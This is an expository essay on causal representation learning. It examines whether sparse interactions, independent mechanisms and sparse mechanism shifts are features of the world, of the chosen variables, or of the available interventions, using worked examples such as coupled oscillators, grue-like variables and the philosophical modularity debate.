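# Whether Sparsity and Mechanism Independence Belong to the World or to the Modeler's Description

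## The assumptions and the question about them

Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for causal variables in raw data. A camera records the brightness of pixels, while a person looking at the same scene describes a hand, a cube and a lamp, which act on one another and which somebody could move one at a time. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) described the task as recovering variables like the hand and the cube from the pixels when nobody has named them beforehand.

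Many sets of variables fit the same pixels equally well. To choose among them, researchers assume that each causal variable depends directly on few others, that the rules connecting the variables are independent of one another, and that a change of circumstances alters only a few of those rules. The mathematics relies heavily on these assumptions, but it is not obvious what makes them true when they are true. They might describe the world itself, or they might come from the variables a modeler picks or the actions somebody can take.

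### Variables, mechanisms and the causal factorization

A variable is any quantity that can take different values, such as the altitude of a weather station or the average temperature there. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as having a causal effect on Y if intervening to set X to one value rather than another can change the distribution of Y. Carrying a thermometer up a mountain changes the temperature it records, but warming it with a lamp does not change its altitude. Altitude therefore affects temperature and not the reverse, although the correlation between them is the same in both directions.

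X is a *direct* cause of Y when its effect does not run entirely through other variables in the model. Directness is thus relative to a list of variables. Put air pressure on the list, and some or all of altitude's effect on temperature may turn out to pass through it. Modelers draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and usually assume that the arrows never form a loop. The direct causes of a variable x_i are its parents, written pa_i, and its *mechanism* is the rule, possibly random, that fixes x_i given those parents, written p(x_i | pa_i). Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution of all the variables:

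p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1 | pa_1) × … × p(x_n | pa_n)

This product is the *causal factorization*. It holds provided no unmeasured variable acts on two or more of the measured ones.

The rules of probability let anyone write p(x, y) as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and both are correct whichever variable is the cause. The two factorizations differ in what stays the same when conditions change. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine two sets of weather stations, one Austrian and one Swiss. The spread of altitudes will differ between the countries, but the way altitude produces temperature should be nearly the same, so p(temperature | altitude) carries over from one country to the other. p(altitude | temperature) does not, because it depends on how many high and low stations each country has.

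The weather stations come from two *environments*, which are settings that each produce a separate dataset. An *intervention* is an action that changes the mechanism of one variable and affects the others only through that variable. Schölkopf and colleagues treat differences between environments as if they were interventions, whether or not anyone intended them.

### Three separate claims

*Sparse interactions* is the claim that each variable depends directly on only a few others. The causal factorization does not require it and is valid even if every variable has all the earlier ones as parents. Having few parents reduces how many numbers are needed to specify the model. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million joint settings, and a full table needs a probability for each. If no variable has more than two parents, each mechanism needs at most four numbers and the whole model at most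 eighty.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) makes this claim about the concepts that people put into words. A sentence about dropping a ball mentions very few variables and still strongly predicts where the ball will end up, whereas no comparable rule predicts one pixel of an image from three others. The ball example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sentence leaves out the person who might catch the ball and the table that might stop it. It shows that a short rule can predict well, but it doesn't show that the ball's position has few direct causes.

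The principle of *independent mechanisms* concerns how the factors relate to one another. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other". Mechanisms do not influence each other if changing one leaves the others unchanged, and they do not inform each other if knowing some of them gives no information about another. Two thermostats from the same factory meet only the first condition, because adjusting one doesn't affect the other, but studying one tells you a good deal about the other.

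Schölkopf and colleagues use data compression to make "do not inform" exact. They represent each mechanism as a string of bits and call two mechanisms independent if compressing the strings together saves no space over compressing them separately. The definition refers to the shortest possible compression, which no algorithm can compute in general, so practical tests must use a substitute. The principle applies to mechanisms, not variables. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated even if the process that put weather stations on mountains has nothing to do with the process that cools mountain air.

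Schölkopf and colleagues' *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis is that small changes of distribution tend to appear in only part of the causal factorization, so that they "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously". The words "small", "tend" and "usually" make the hypothesis imprecise. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) replace them with the checkable condition that at least one mechanism changes between environments and at least one does not. This condition is precise but weak, since a system of a hundred variables meets it even when ninety-nine mechanisms change. Perry and colleagues also say that sparse mechanism shift is a hypothesis about causal systems, not a fact, and that it is hard to verify.

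Schölkopf and colleagues present the hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but it requires a further assumption. Independence stops a change in one mechanism from spreading to the rest, but it doesn't limit how many mechanisms change at once. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and each changes between two countries with probability 0.1, independently of the others. On average, one changes. If the probability is 0.9 instead, nine change on average, and all ten change about 35% of the time, although the mechanisms are as independent as before. Independent mechanisms alone therefore do not rule out a *dense shift*, in which many small changes affect every part of a system at once.

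Sparse interactions do not guarantee sparse shifts, since every mechanism in a sparsely connected system could change at once. Sparse shifts can also occur in densely connected systems, and Perry and colleagues illustrate them with three variables that are all linked to each other.

### A two-variable example

Let X be whether it rained overnight and Y whether the pavement is wet in the morning. Rain wets the pavement nine times in ten, and on dry nights something else, perhaps a street sweeper, wets it two times in ten. It rains on half of all nights in one season and on 80% in the next, and nothing else changes.

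| Factor | Drier season | Wetter season |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal factorization* | | |
| P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *Reverse factorization* | | |
| P(Y=1) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| P(X=1 given Y=1) | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| P(X=1 given Y=0) | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The new share of wet mornings is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The chance of rain given a wet pavement is 0.72 / 0.76, or about 0.95. So changing only P(X) in the causal factorization changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y) in the reverse factorization. A learner that stores the causal factorization has to update one number, while a learner that stores the reverse factorization has to update three.

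The reverse factors are also related to each other. If only the frequency of rain varies, P(Y=1) equals 0.2 + 0.7 × P(X=1). Anyone who knows the two wetting rates can therefore use the share of wet mornings to calculate the share of rainy nights, and then P(X=1 given Y=1). In the causal factorization, the frequency of rain can take any value while the wetting rates stay fixed.

Perry and colleagues prove in general that if X causes Y and either causal factor changes, both reverse factors change. They assume *faithfulness*, which excludes exact cancellations. In the rain example, a cancellation would occur if the chance of rain stayed at 50% while the wetting rates moved from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3. The share of wet mornings would stay at exactly 0.55, so only one reverse factor would change and the two factorizations would tie.

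Barring such accidents, a learner can tell cause from effect by comparing the environments and picking the direction in which fewer factors changed. This method depends on the shift being sparse. If the frequency of rain and the wetting rates both change, two factors change in each direction, and the learner can't tell which direction is right.

### Why learners need some such restriction

In the rain example the variables were given. Finding them is harder. Suppose that hidden variables s are statistically independent and that an unknown smooth, invertible function f turns them into the observed data x = f(s). An obvious strategy is to search for a transformation of x whose outputs are independent and take those outputs as the hidden variables. If f is linear and at most one hidden variable is Gaussian (bell-shaped), this recovers the variables up to their order and scale. Such results establish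 *identifiability*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine the hidden variables up to harmless changes, such as changes in order and scale.

The strategy fails when f can be any smooth function. The survey *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains why with a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. Given the heights and weights of many adults, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of the people fall in the bottom tenth, so the percentile is independent of height. If we start from weight instead, or from some smooth mixture of the two, we get a different independent pair, so independence cannot single out one pair as the real one. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely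 many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing function.

Almost twenty years later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) made the same point about deep learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Many groups were then training networks to produce "disentangled" representations, in which a change to one underlying factor changes one coordinate. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent hidden variables can be mapped one-to-one, in infinitely many ways, to new variables with the same distribution that are completely entangled with the old ones, meaning that each new variable depends on every old one. Both sets produce the same observations, so observations alone cannot determine which set a learner has found.

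Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, and they acknowledge that real ones may have structure a learner could exploit.

Identifiability therefore has to be "bought back with extra structure", as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) puts it. There are several ways to pay:

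- **Restrict the mixing function.** *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) cites a proof that maps which preserve angles are enough. Gresele and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, propose an independence condition on the mixing itself: moving different hidden variables must push the observation in perpendicular directions. That excludes Darmois's solutions.
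- **Use data whose distribution changes.** If the hidden variables vary differently in different stretches of time, they must be independent within each stretch, and every stretch adds constraints that a false solution has to meet.
- **Assume that few mechanisms change.** *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) finds the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis behind a long list of methods in causal learning.

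Perry and colleagues quantify how much sparse shifts help when the variables are known but the directions of the arrows between them are not. They give a lower bound on the chance that counting mechanism changes will favor a variable's true parents over a given wrong set. If each mechanism differs between any two environments with probability 0.5, the chance is at least 94% with twenty environments. If the probability is 0.95, so that nearly every mechanism changes between any two environments, the lower bound drops to about 39%.

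All these results are conditional. A theorem showing that the right variables can be recovered if shifts are sparse gives no reason to think that shifts are sparse. Someone who wants to rely on it needs to know where the sparsity would come from.

### Three answers

One answer is that sparsity and mechanism independence belong to the world. On this view, physical processes come in separate pieces, and a learner that finds sparse interactions and independent mechanisms has found something that was there before anyone modeled it. Schölkopf and colleagues lean this way when they trace all statistical dependence to physical mechanisms and suggest that a model should mirror whatever modularity the world has. Goyal and Bengio offer a reason to expect such structure: an action happens at some place and time, so it can directly affect only a few high-level variables, and its other effects follow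 from those changes. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) goes further, claiming that the correct causal factorization will always yield independent mechanisms.

Another view is that sparsity and independence belong to the description, meaning the modeler's choice of variables, coordinates and scale. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a finger moves and a cube falls. The change is sparse when described by the positions of the finger and cube, but spread over much of the image when described by pixels, and turning the camera can alter every pixel. Goyal and Bengio advise modelers to restructure the representation until no mechanism carries information about another, which makes independence a test of whether the variables are well chosen.

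Perry and colleagues consider descriptions at different levels of detail. No mechanism ever shifts in a description that uses the microscopic laws of nature, while all of them shift in one with a few crude variables and many unmeasured causes. Sparse shifts appear somewhere in between. Someone who thinks sparsity and mechanism independence belong to the world can accept these examples and reply that the world still determines which descriptions succeed.

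The last answer is based on the actions available on a system. On a sink with separate hot and cold taps, turning the hot tap changes one flow and leaves the other alone, but it changes both the temperature and the total amount of water. If a single-lever mixer replaces the taps, swinging the lever sideways changes the temperature and leaves the total roughly constant, while both flows change. The water and pipes are the same in both cases, but which pair of variables changes one at a time depends on the handle. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) takes this approach to abstract quantities such as gross national product, defining causal structure by a set of elementary actions that each change one mechanism. Schölkopf and colleagues also grant that the variables a learner can extract depend on the interventions and shifts it observes.

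Which of these answers is right matters for the claim that abstractions converge, meaning that different learners modeling the same world will settle on much the same high-level variables. The theory of natural latents is one way to formalize this claim mathematically. If sparsity and independence belong to the world, all learners that look for them have the same target. But if they depend on the description or on the available actions, two learners could each find sparse, independent variables and still not find the same ones.

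## Mathematical arguments: what a change of variables does to sparsity and independence

Two people can correctly describe the same system in different variables and still disagree about what is sparse in it. Whether they agree depends partly on algebra, and a system of two weights on springs shows how they can disagree.

### Two coupled oscillators

Two equal weights slide along a line between two walls. A spring of stiffness k = 1 ties each weight to the wall beside it, and a weaker spring of stiffness c = 0.5 joins the weights to each other. Write x_1 and x_2 for how far each weight is from its resting place. If both masses are 1, Newton's law gives:

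acceleration of x_1 = −1.5 x_1 + 0.5 x_2

acceleration of x_2 = 0.5 x_1 − 1.5 x_2

The 1.5 is k + c, because two springs resist when one weight moves and the other stays still. Reversing the signs and collecting the coefficients gives the *stiffness matrix*, [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]. Each row is the rule for one variable, and the off-diagonal entries are the interactions.

The scaled sum and difference of the positions, q_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and q_2 = (x_1 − x_2)/√2, which physicists call *normal modes*, describe the same motion. Adding the two equations shows that q_1 accelerates at −q_1, and subtracting them shows that q_2 accelerates at −2q_2, so the stiffness matrix becomes [[1, 0], [0, 2]]. When the weights swing together, the middle spring never stretches. When they swing in opposite directions, it stretches twice as far as either weight moves, which is why the second diagonal entry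 is k + 2c. The change loses no information, since anyone who knows the modes can work out the positions. Because the modes do not depend on each other as the positions do, they are the better variables by the standard of sparse interactions.

Now suppose somebody stiffens one of the springs by 0.4.

| Setting | Positions | Entries changed | Normal modes | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] | – | [[1, 0], [0, 2]] | – |
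| First wall spring stiffer | [[1.9, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]] | 1 | [[1.2, 0.2], [0.2, 2.2]] | 4 |
| Middle spring stiffer | [[1.9, −0.9], [−0.9, 1.9]] | 4 | [[1, 0], [0, 2.8]] | 1 |

Stiffening a wall spring changes one entry when the system is described in positions and all four when it is described in modes, and it makes the modes interact. Stiffening the middle spring changes all four entries in positions and only one in modes. The ranking is the same if we count whole rules instead of entries. The wall spring changes the rules for one position and both modes, while the middle spring changes the rules for both positions and one mode.

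So sparse interactions and sparse shifts can favor different variables, and the variables that sparse shifts favor depend on what gets changed. Two learners could study identical machines, both looking for the variables in which the fewest rules change. If one only sees the first wall spring replaced and the other only sees the middle spring replaced, the first will settle on positions and the second on modes.

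Someone who thinks that sparsity belongs to the world can fairly reply that exactly one spring changed each time. In any coordinates, the energy of the system is a sum of three terms, one per spring, and each replacement alters one term. But the three springs do not supply three causal variables, because the stretch of the middle spring is the difference between x_1 and x_2 and can't change unless the stretch of at least one other spring also changes. Listing the springs still doesn't settle which two variables to use.

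The difference between the two descriptions grows with the number of weights. In a chain of 100 weights connected by equal springs between two walls, the position matrix has 298 nonzero entries and the mode matrix has 100. Replacing the spring at one end changes one entry of the position matrix and all 10,000 entries of the mode matrix.

### One setting or many

The oscillators had to have modes that do not interact, because every symmetric matrix becomes diagonal along some set of perpendicular directions (the spectral theorem). The same is true of any arrangement of weights and springs, however complicated, if the forces grow in proportion to the displacements. Finding non-interacting variables in one setting is therefore no evidence that the system is made of separate parts. Statisticians face a milder version of this problem in regression, where the predictors that seem to matter can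 depend on how they code their categories.

No linear change of variables removes the interactions in both the original system and the one with the stiffer wall spring. Two symmetric matrices K and K′ become diagonal in the same variables only if they commute, meaning that K K′ = K′ K, and the matrices for these two systems do not commute. The altered system has its own non-interacting modes, but they point about 11 degrees away from the old ones. In its slower mode, the second weight swings about one and a half times as far as the first, whereas in the original system's slower mode the two move equally.

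A rotation of n variables has n(n−1)/2 adjustable angles, and a symmetric matrix has the same number of distinct off-diagonal entries. With ten variables, there are 45 angles to remove 45 interactions. With five settings, there are 225 interactions but still only 45 angles, so no rotation can remove them all if the matrices are picked at random. The number of settings whose matrices can always be made diagonal together depends on the problem. For covariance matrices, a modeler may stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them, which is enough for two settings but generally not three.

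Sparsity in a single setting is therefore easy to get by changing variables, but sparsity in the same variables across many settings constrains the system. In the oscillator example, if only the middle spring's stiffness c varies, the same two modes stay free of interactions at every value of c because the wall springs are equally stiff. With unequal wall springs, no one pair of modes stays free of interactions once c takes a second value. A learner that finds the modes stable over many values of c has therefore learned a fact about the apparatus. That finding is relative to the range of settings, though, and the pattern would have disappeared if the range had included changes to one wall spring.

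### Independence as incompressibility

We judge whether interactions and shifts are sparse by counting them, so their sparsity depends on what the modeler chooses to count. The "do not inform" half of the independent-mechanisms principle seems less dependent on that choice, because it concerns information rather than coordinates.

The compression definition of it comes from Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, the preprint of an article they published in 2010. They write K(x) for the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer. The information that two strings share is then:

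I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

Their postulate accepts a causal graph only if the mechanisms share no information in this sense, so that the shortest description of the joint distribution is simply the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms laid end to end:

K(p(x_1, …, x_n)) = K(p(x_1 | pa_1)) + … + K(p(x_n | pa_n)), up to a constant

One of their examples shows how this can reveal a causal direction. Let X be a switch that is up or down with equal chance, and let Y be the reading on a noisy meter. The readings form a bell curve of width σ, centered at μ + λ when the switch is up and at μ − λ when it is down. In the causal direction, from X to Y, P(X) is the distribution of a fair coin toss and contains no information about the meter.

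In the reverse direction, P(Y) is a curve made of two overlapping bell curves, and it depends on all three numbers. The probability that the switch is up given a reading is an S-shaped curve centered on μ, with a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Anyone can therefore work out P(X | Y) from P(Y) alone. If Y caused X, something would have had to tune the S-curve to match the bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that an S-curve with an unrelated center and slope would give a different joint distribution, in which the readings for each switch position no longer form a bell curve.

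The weak point is that Kolmogorov complexity is fixed only up to a constant. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen recall an old form of the difficulty. Leibniz noticed that any scatter of ink spots fits some equation, and that we would call the equation a law only if it were simple, which leaves open what makes an equation simple. Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity relative to a universal computer, in effect a programming language. Translating between two languages takes an interpreter of fixed length, so the complexity of the same equation can differ between them by up to that length.

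For a given pair of mechanisms, the choice between two universal languages can decide whether the mechanisms count as independent. Suppose that two mechanisms are unrelated strings of 20 bits each. Adding to the language a symbol for the bit-by-bit difference between the strings lets a very short program turn the first string into the second. The mechanisms then share nearly all of their 20 bits, so they are dependent. Adding a symbol for the first string instead gives that string a very short description, which leaves almost nothing for the two to share, so they are independent.

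Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge that their equations make sense for strings that grow without limit, where a constant stops mattering. For fixed strings that represent real objects, they say, the threshold for calling two of them dependent depends heavily on context, and they don't specify one. They also treat dependence as relative to background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a lot of information, but most of it disappears once the description language includes what human genomes have in common. They conclude that causality is also relative to background knowledge.

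The definition still has content. The rigged language makes one unrelated pair look dependent because its designer hid 20 bits inside it. To do the same for a thousand unrelated pairs, the designer would have to build in a thousand such differences, which would make the language extremely long. As with the springs, it is easy to choose a description that arranges one case but hard to choose one that arranges many.

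Applying the definition to data requires further choices. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes that nobody can determine a joint distribution completely, which makes it hard to give the postulate empirical content. Because K is uncomputable, researchers usually use *minimum description length* instead, which searches only a chosen class of models and counts the bits needed to specify the model plus the bits needed to specify the data given the model.

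Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, prove that an idealized two-part score of this kind leads on average to the same conclusion as the original postulate. Their score still uses Kolmogorov complexity. Practical versions replace it with a model class, such as binary trees, which then serves as the programming language. Researchers still build on the postulate. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025), for example, uses it to trace anomalies through a causal network.

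### A test that percentiles defeat

There is also a way of testing independence that avoids program lengths altogether. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, designed it for the hard case in which Y is an exact, increasing function f of X, so that there is no noise to give the direction away. Both variables run from 0 to 1, and p(x) is the density of the cause. If nature chose p and f separately, the places where X values pile up should have nothing to do with the places where f is steep. *Information-geometric causal inference* expresses this as zero covariance between log f′(x), the logarithm of the slope, and p(x):

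∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx − ∫ log f′(x) dx = 0

The covariance is computed as if x were spread evenly over the interval, so the uniform distribution is the reference. If X is uniform and Y = X², the condition holds from X to Y because a constant density can't covary with anything. It fails from Y to X because squares of numbers between 0 and 1 cluster near 0, where the inverse function, the square root, is also steepest. The covariance in that direction is 0.5, so a learner would correctly infer that X is the cause.

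Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of their condition "the most delicate part of our theory". They show that replacing the uniform reference density with a Gaussian one can reverse the inferred direction when X and Y have different variances, although this was surprisingly rare in their experiments. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) extends the principle to other reference densities, so the modeler must choose one.

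Rescaling undermines the condition more than changing the reference does. Anyone can replace a variable with its percentile by applying its cumulative distribution function. Percentiles are uniform by construction, so the condition then holds for every f. Suppose that X has density 2x, which makes high values more common, and Y = X³.

| Variables used | Covariance with X as cause | Covariance with Y as cause | Inferred cause |
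|---|---|---|---|
| Both as measured | 1.00 | 0.33 | Y |
| X in percentiles | 0 | 0.17 | X |
| Y in percentiles | 0.50 | 0 | Y |

All three rows describe the same pairs of numbers, but converting X to percentiles switches which variable is inferred to be the cause. The conversion also works against the algorithmic definition of independence. A uniform distribution takes almost no bits to describe, so it can share almost no information with the mechanism. Any irregularities in the original distribution are now part of the function.

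In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele and colleagues explained what this means for learners that must find hidden variables. Darmois's false solutions automatically pass the information-geometric test because they consist of percentiles. A learner can also turn two uniform variables into Gaussian ones, rotate the pair by any angle and turn them back. The results are still uniform and independent, and they still pass the test, even though each mixes both of the original variables.

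The test works only when someone has already fixed the variables and their distributions carry information. In that situation, Daniušis and colleagues report strong results on real data from several fields, probably because people did not choose units such as meters or years by looking at the distribution of the dataset being tested.

Having more than one environment again limits the trick. In the earlier example of Austrian and Swiss weather stations, the median station might be at 600 meters in Austria and 1,000 meters in Switzerland. Ranking stations by altitude percentile within each country gives both countries the same distribution of ranks, but the rule from rank to temperature then differs between them. If air cools by 6.5 degrees per kilometer, the difference at the median is 2.6 degrees.

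The new scale turns a *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of the input, into a *conditional shift*, a change in the distribution of the outcome given the input. With two variables, only one factor changes on either scale. But if we add air pressure as a second effect of altitude, the rules for temperature and pressure both change between populations when the scale is fitted to one of them, whereas in meters only the distribution of altitudes changes.

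### Gerrymandered variables

Philosophers know this kind of maneuver from a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines an emerald as *grue* if it is either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the unobserved ones to be green, and the puzzle is to explain why. Pointing out that the definition of grue mentions observation doesn't solve it, because someone who grew up with grue and its opposite would have to mention observation to define green.

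*Variable Definition and Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2007) finds the same symmetry in causal systems. Its example has two particles that stay wherever somebody puts them, at positions P_1 and P_2. An equivalent description uses C = 2P_1 + P_2 and D = P_1 + 2P_2. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both new variables, C to 3 and D to 6. Likewise, lowering C to 4 while leaving D at 8 requires moving both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

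The obvious reply is that the positions, unlike the mixtures, are located in separate places. To change C alone, someone would have to adjust both particles at once, in a way that depends on where each of them is. Spirtes agrees that no reliable mechanism could do this without sending a signal faster than light. The appeal to location is strong in physics, and some results in quantum theory suggest that a description with only local interactions is nearly unique when one exists.

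Spirtes doubts that it helps in the fields where people most need causal inference. Inflation and gross domestic product do not occupy separate regions of space, and neither do intelligence and an authoritarian personality. Real actions also do not come labeled with the variable they change. A drug might lower one kind of cholesterol, or it might lower the total and leave the difference between the two kinds unchanged.

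Another reply is that sparse descriptions can make causal inference simpler. When P_1 and P_2 are statistically independent with equal variances, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, even though neither causes the other and no hidden variable causes both. Spirtes also rewrites a system with a single arrow, from A to B, in terms of 2A + B and A + 2B. At equilibrium, the new variables depend on each other in a loop and their noise terms are correlated. When he wrote, no known algorithm provably recovered graphs with both features. A bad choice of variables can therefore turn an easy inference problem into an unsolved one, which is a practical reason to look for sparse descriptions.

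One description is not always simpler than the others, though. Let A and B be two independent coin flips, and let C record whether they differ. Any two of the three determine the third, so a modeler can use A and B, A and C, or B and C. If both coins are fair, the members of each pair are independent, and the three descriptions are equally simple. Grue has this structure if we suppose that every emerald is either green or blue. If A records whether an emerald is green and B records whether it has been observed, then A and B differ exactly when the emerald is not grue.

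The coins also show why "change C and nothing else" can be ambiguous. Flipping C requires flipping B if A is held fixed, or flipping A if B is held fixed. This ambiguity remains even if both coins are biased, although the tie between the descriptions then disappears.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, a standard tool in the social sciences. He then explored how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help choose among the rival sets of variables.

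A popular answer to Goodman is counterfactual. If nobody had observed a given green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. This seems right, but it assumes that color stays fixed when observation changes. Someone who held grueness fixed instead would conclude that the unobserved emerald would have been blue. We have excellent grounds for thinking that looking at a stone does not alter it, but they come from what we know about light and minerals, not from the logic of "green" and "grue". The counterfactual answer therefore depends on facts about mechanisms, which supports the view that the world partly determines which variables are good ones. However, a learner that doesn't yet know those facts can't get them from the counterfactual answer.

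*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proposes defining variables by the effects of manipulations. Two detailed states belong to the same value of a causal variable if setting the system to either one has the same probabilistic effect. Total cholesterol fails this test, because the same total can be good or bad for the heart depending on its composition. This definition determines which differences matter for a given effect. But if four groups of states remain, there are still three ways to describe them with two yes-or-no variables, as with the coins.

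The problem matters for *interventionism*, Jim Woodward's account of causal explanation, on which to explain an outcome is to say how it would change under interventions. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the account doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it can't show that the abstract explanations of biology or economics are ever the best ones. A defender can answer that variables serve a purpose, and that once someone chooses the purpose, the system determines which variables achieve it. For instance, gas pressure is stable enough over human scales of time and size for people to measure and control it, and the physics of gases explains why.

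In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong calls an intervention well-defined if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it, which makes the purpose part of the definition. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* puts more weight on practical limits and justifies variables by the measurements, data and modeling techniques available to scientists. On this view, two groups with different instruments could be right to use different variables.

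Most of these replies rely on what somebody can do to the system, which the mathematics does not specify. In a causal model, an "intervention" is an operation on symbols, and it is as easy to perform on C as on P_1. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that modelers must state which real action corresponds to which operation in the model, since otherwise it is unclear what the model predicts.

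## What makes a change a change to one mechanism

Real actions are difficult to match to the interventions in a model because the usual definition of an intervention is circular. An intervention on X must affect other variables only through X. To tell whether an action meets this condition, we need to know which variables it affects directly, but that is the kind of causal knowledge we were supposed to get from interventions.

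### How a causal model can become impossible to refute

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* illustrates the problem with a conversation between two imaginary researchers. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and knows that nothing else acts on both. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution, which has an average of 0. Omar tries something, but B still varies, so Sofia asks him to try again. The next time, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. On the third try, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

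Nothing Omar did could have proved her wrong, because she predicted that an intervention on B would leave A alone, and she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it does. Someone who thinks B causes A can defend that view in the same way. If B causes A, setting B to 5 should raise the average of A to 2.5. When Omar reports that the average stayed at 0, they can reply that he must have changed A's mechanism too. Under a rule like Sofia's, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test.

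It is surprisingly hard to write a better rule. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* lists four conditions that a rule for matching actions to interventions should apparently meet:

- If an action produces exactly the data that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
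- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeler has listed.
- An action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four gives the same verdicts as Sofia's for every action that changes the data.

We can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Suppose an action counts as an intervention on B whenever it changes B's mechanism, even if it also changes A's. Omar's second try then counts, and it refutes Sofia's model, since A did not keep its usual distribution. But A may still cause B, and Omar may have interfered with both. Under this rule, even a good model is refuted if anyone can perform a single action that changes two mechanisms.

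Interventionists have a standard reply to the charge of circularity, which is that testing whether X causes Y requires us to know how our action works, but not whether X causes Y. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that this helps much. They imagine a box with a row of knobs and a row of voltmeters, and ask how we could find out whether the third knob intervenes only on the third voltage. We could open the box and follow the wires from the knob, but following the wires between the voltages is no harder. In economics, we have no wires to follow, and the effect of a policy on gross national product is likely to be as unclear as the effect of gross national product on employment.

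### The dispute over modularity

Philosophers call a causal system *modular* if each of its mechanisms can change while the others stay the same. Modularity is the "do not influence" half of the independent-mechanisms principle. Philosophers disagree about whether every causal system is modular.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, connect modularity to the *causal Markov condition*, the assumption behind the causal factorization. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. They argue that anyone who holds that causes are means of manipulating their effects must accept this condition.

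The argument is roughly this. Suppose that X does not cause Y, and hold the direct causes of X fixed. Any variation left in X must come from influences that act on X alone, so it works like a series of small interventions on X. If Y still varied with X, changing X would change Y, and X would therefore cause Y, which contradicts the assumption. So X and Y must be independent once we know the direct causes of X.

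The weak step is the claim that the leftover influences act on X alone. Suppose an unstable nucleus has a 50% chance of splitting within the hour, and when it splits, one fragment reaches a detector on the left and the other a detector on the right. Knowing the state of the nucleus beforehand doesn't tell us whether it will split, so the two detectors remain perfectly correlated even though neither affects the other. We could restore the condition by adding the split as a variable. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, argue more generally that such spontaneous correlations violate expectations built into the idea of causes as means of manipulation. That may explain why people find these correlations strange, but it doesn't show that they never occur.

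There are also objections to the logic. Cartwright (2007), in *From metaphysics to method*, points out that the proof uses the premise that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, rather than the converse premise that causes can manipulate their effects. This seems right, at least for the argument as sketched above, which infers "X causes Y" from "changing X changes Y". *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) finds the argument invalid and its conclusion substantially weaker than the causal Markov condition. Part of the trouble is that the argument states modularity for pairs of variables, and, as the coin example showed, variables can be independent in every pair without being independent all together. According to the same paper, a reformulated modularity principle would make the argument valid, but the result probably would not be very informative.

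Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, had already conceded gaps in the original argument and restated it. Even if the restatement succeeds, it shows only that modularity supports the factorization. We would still need a reason to think that systems are modular.

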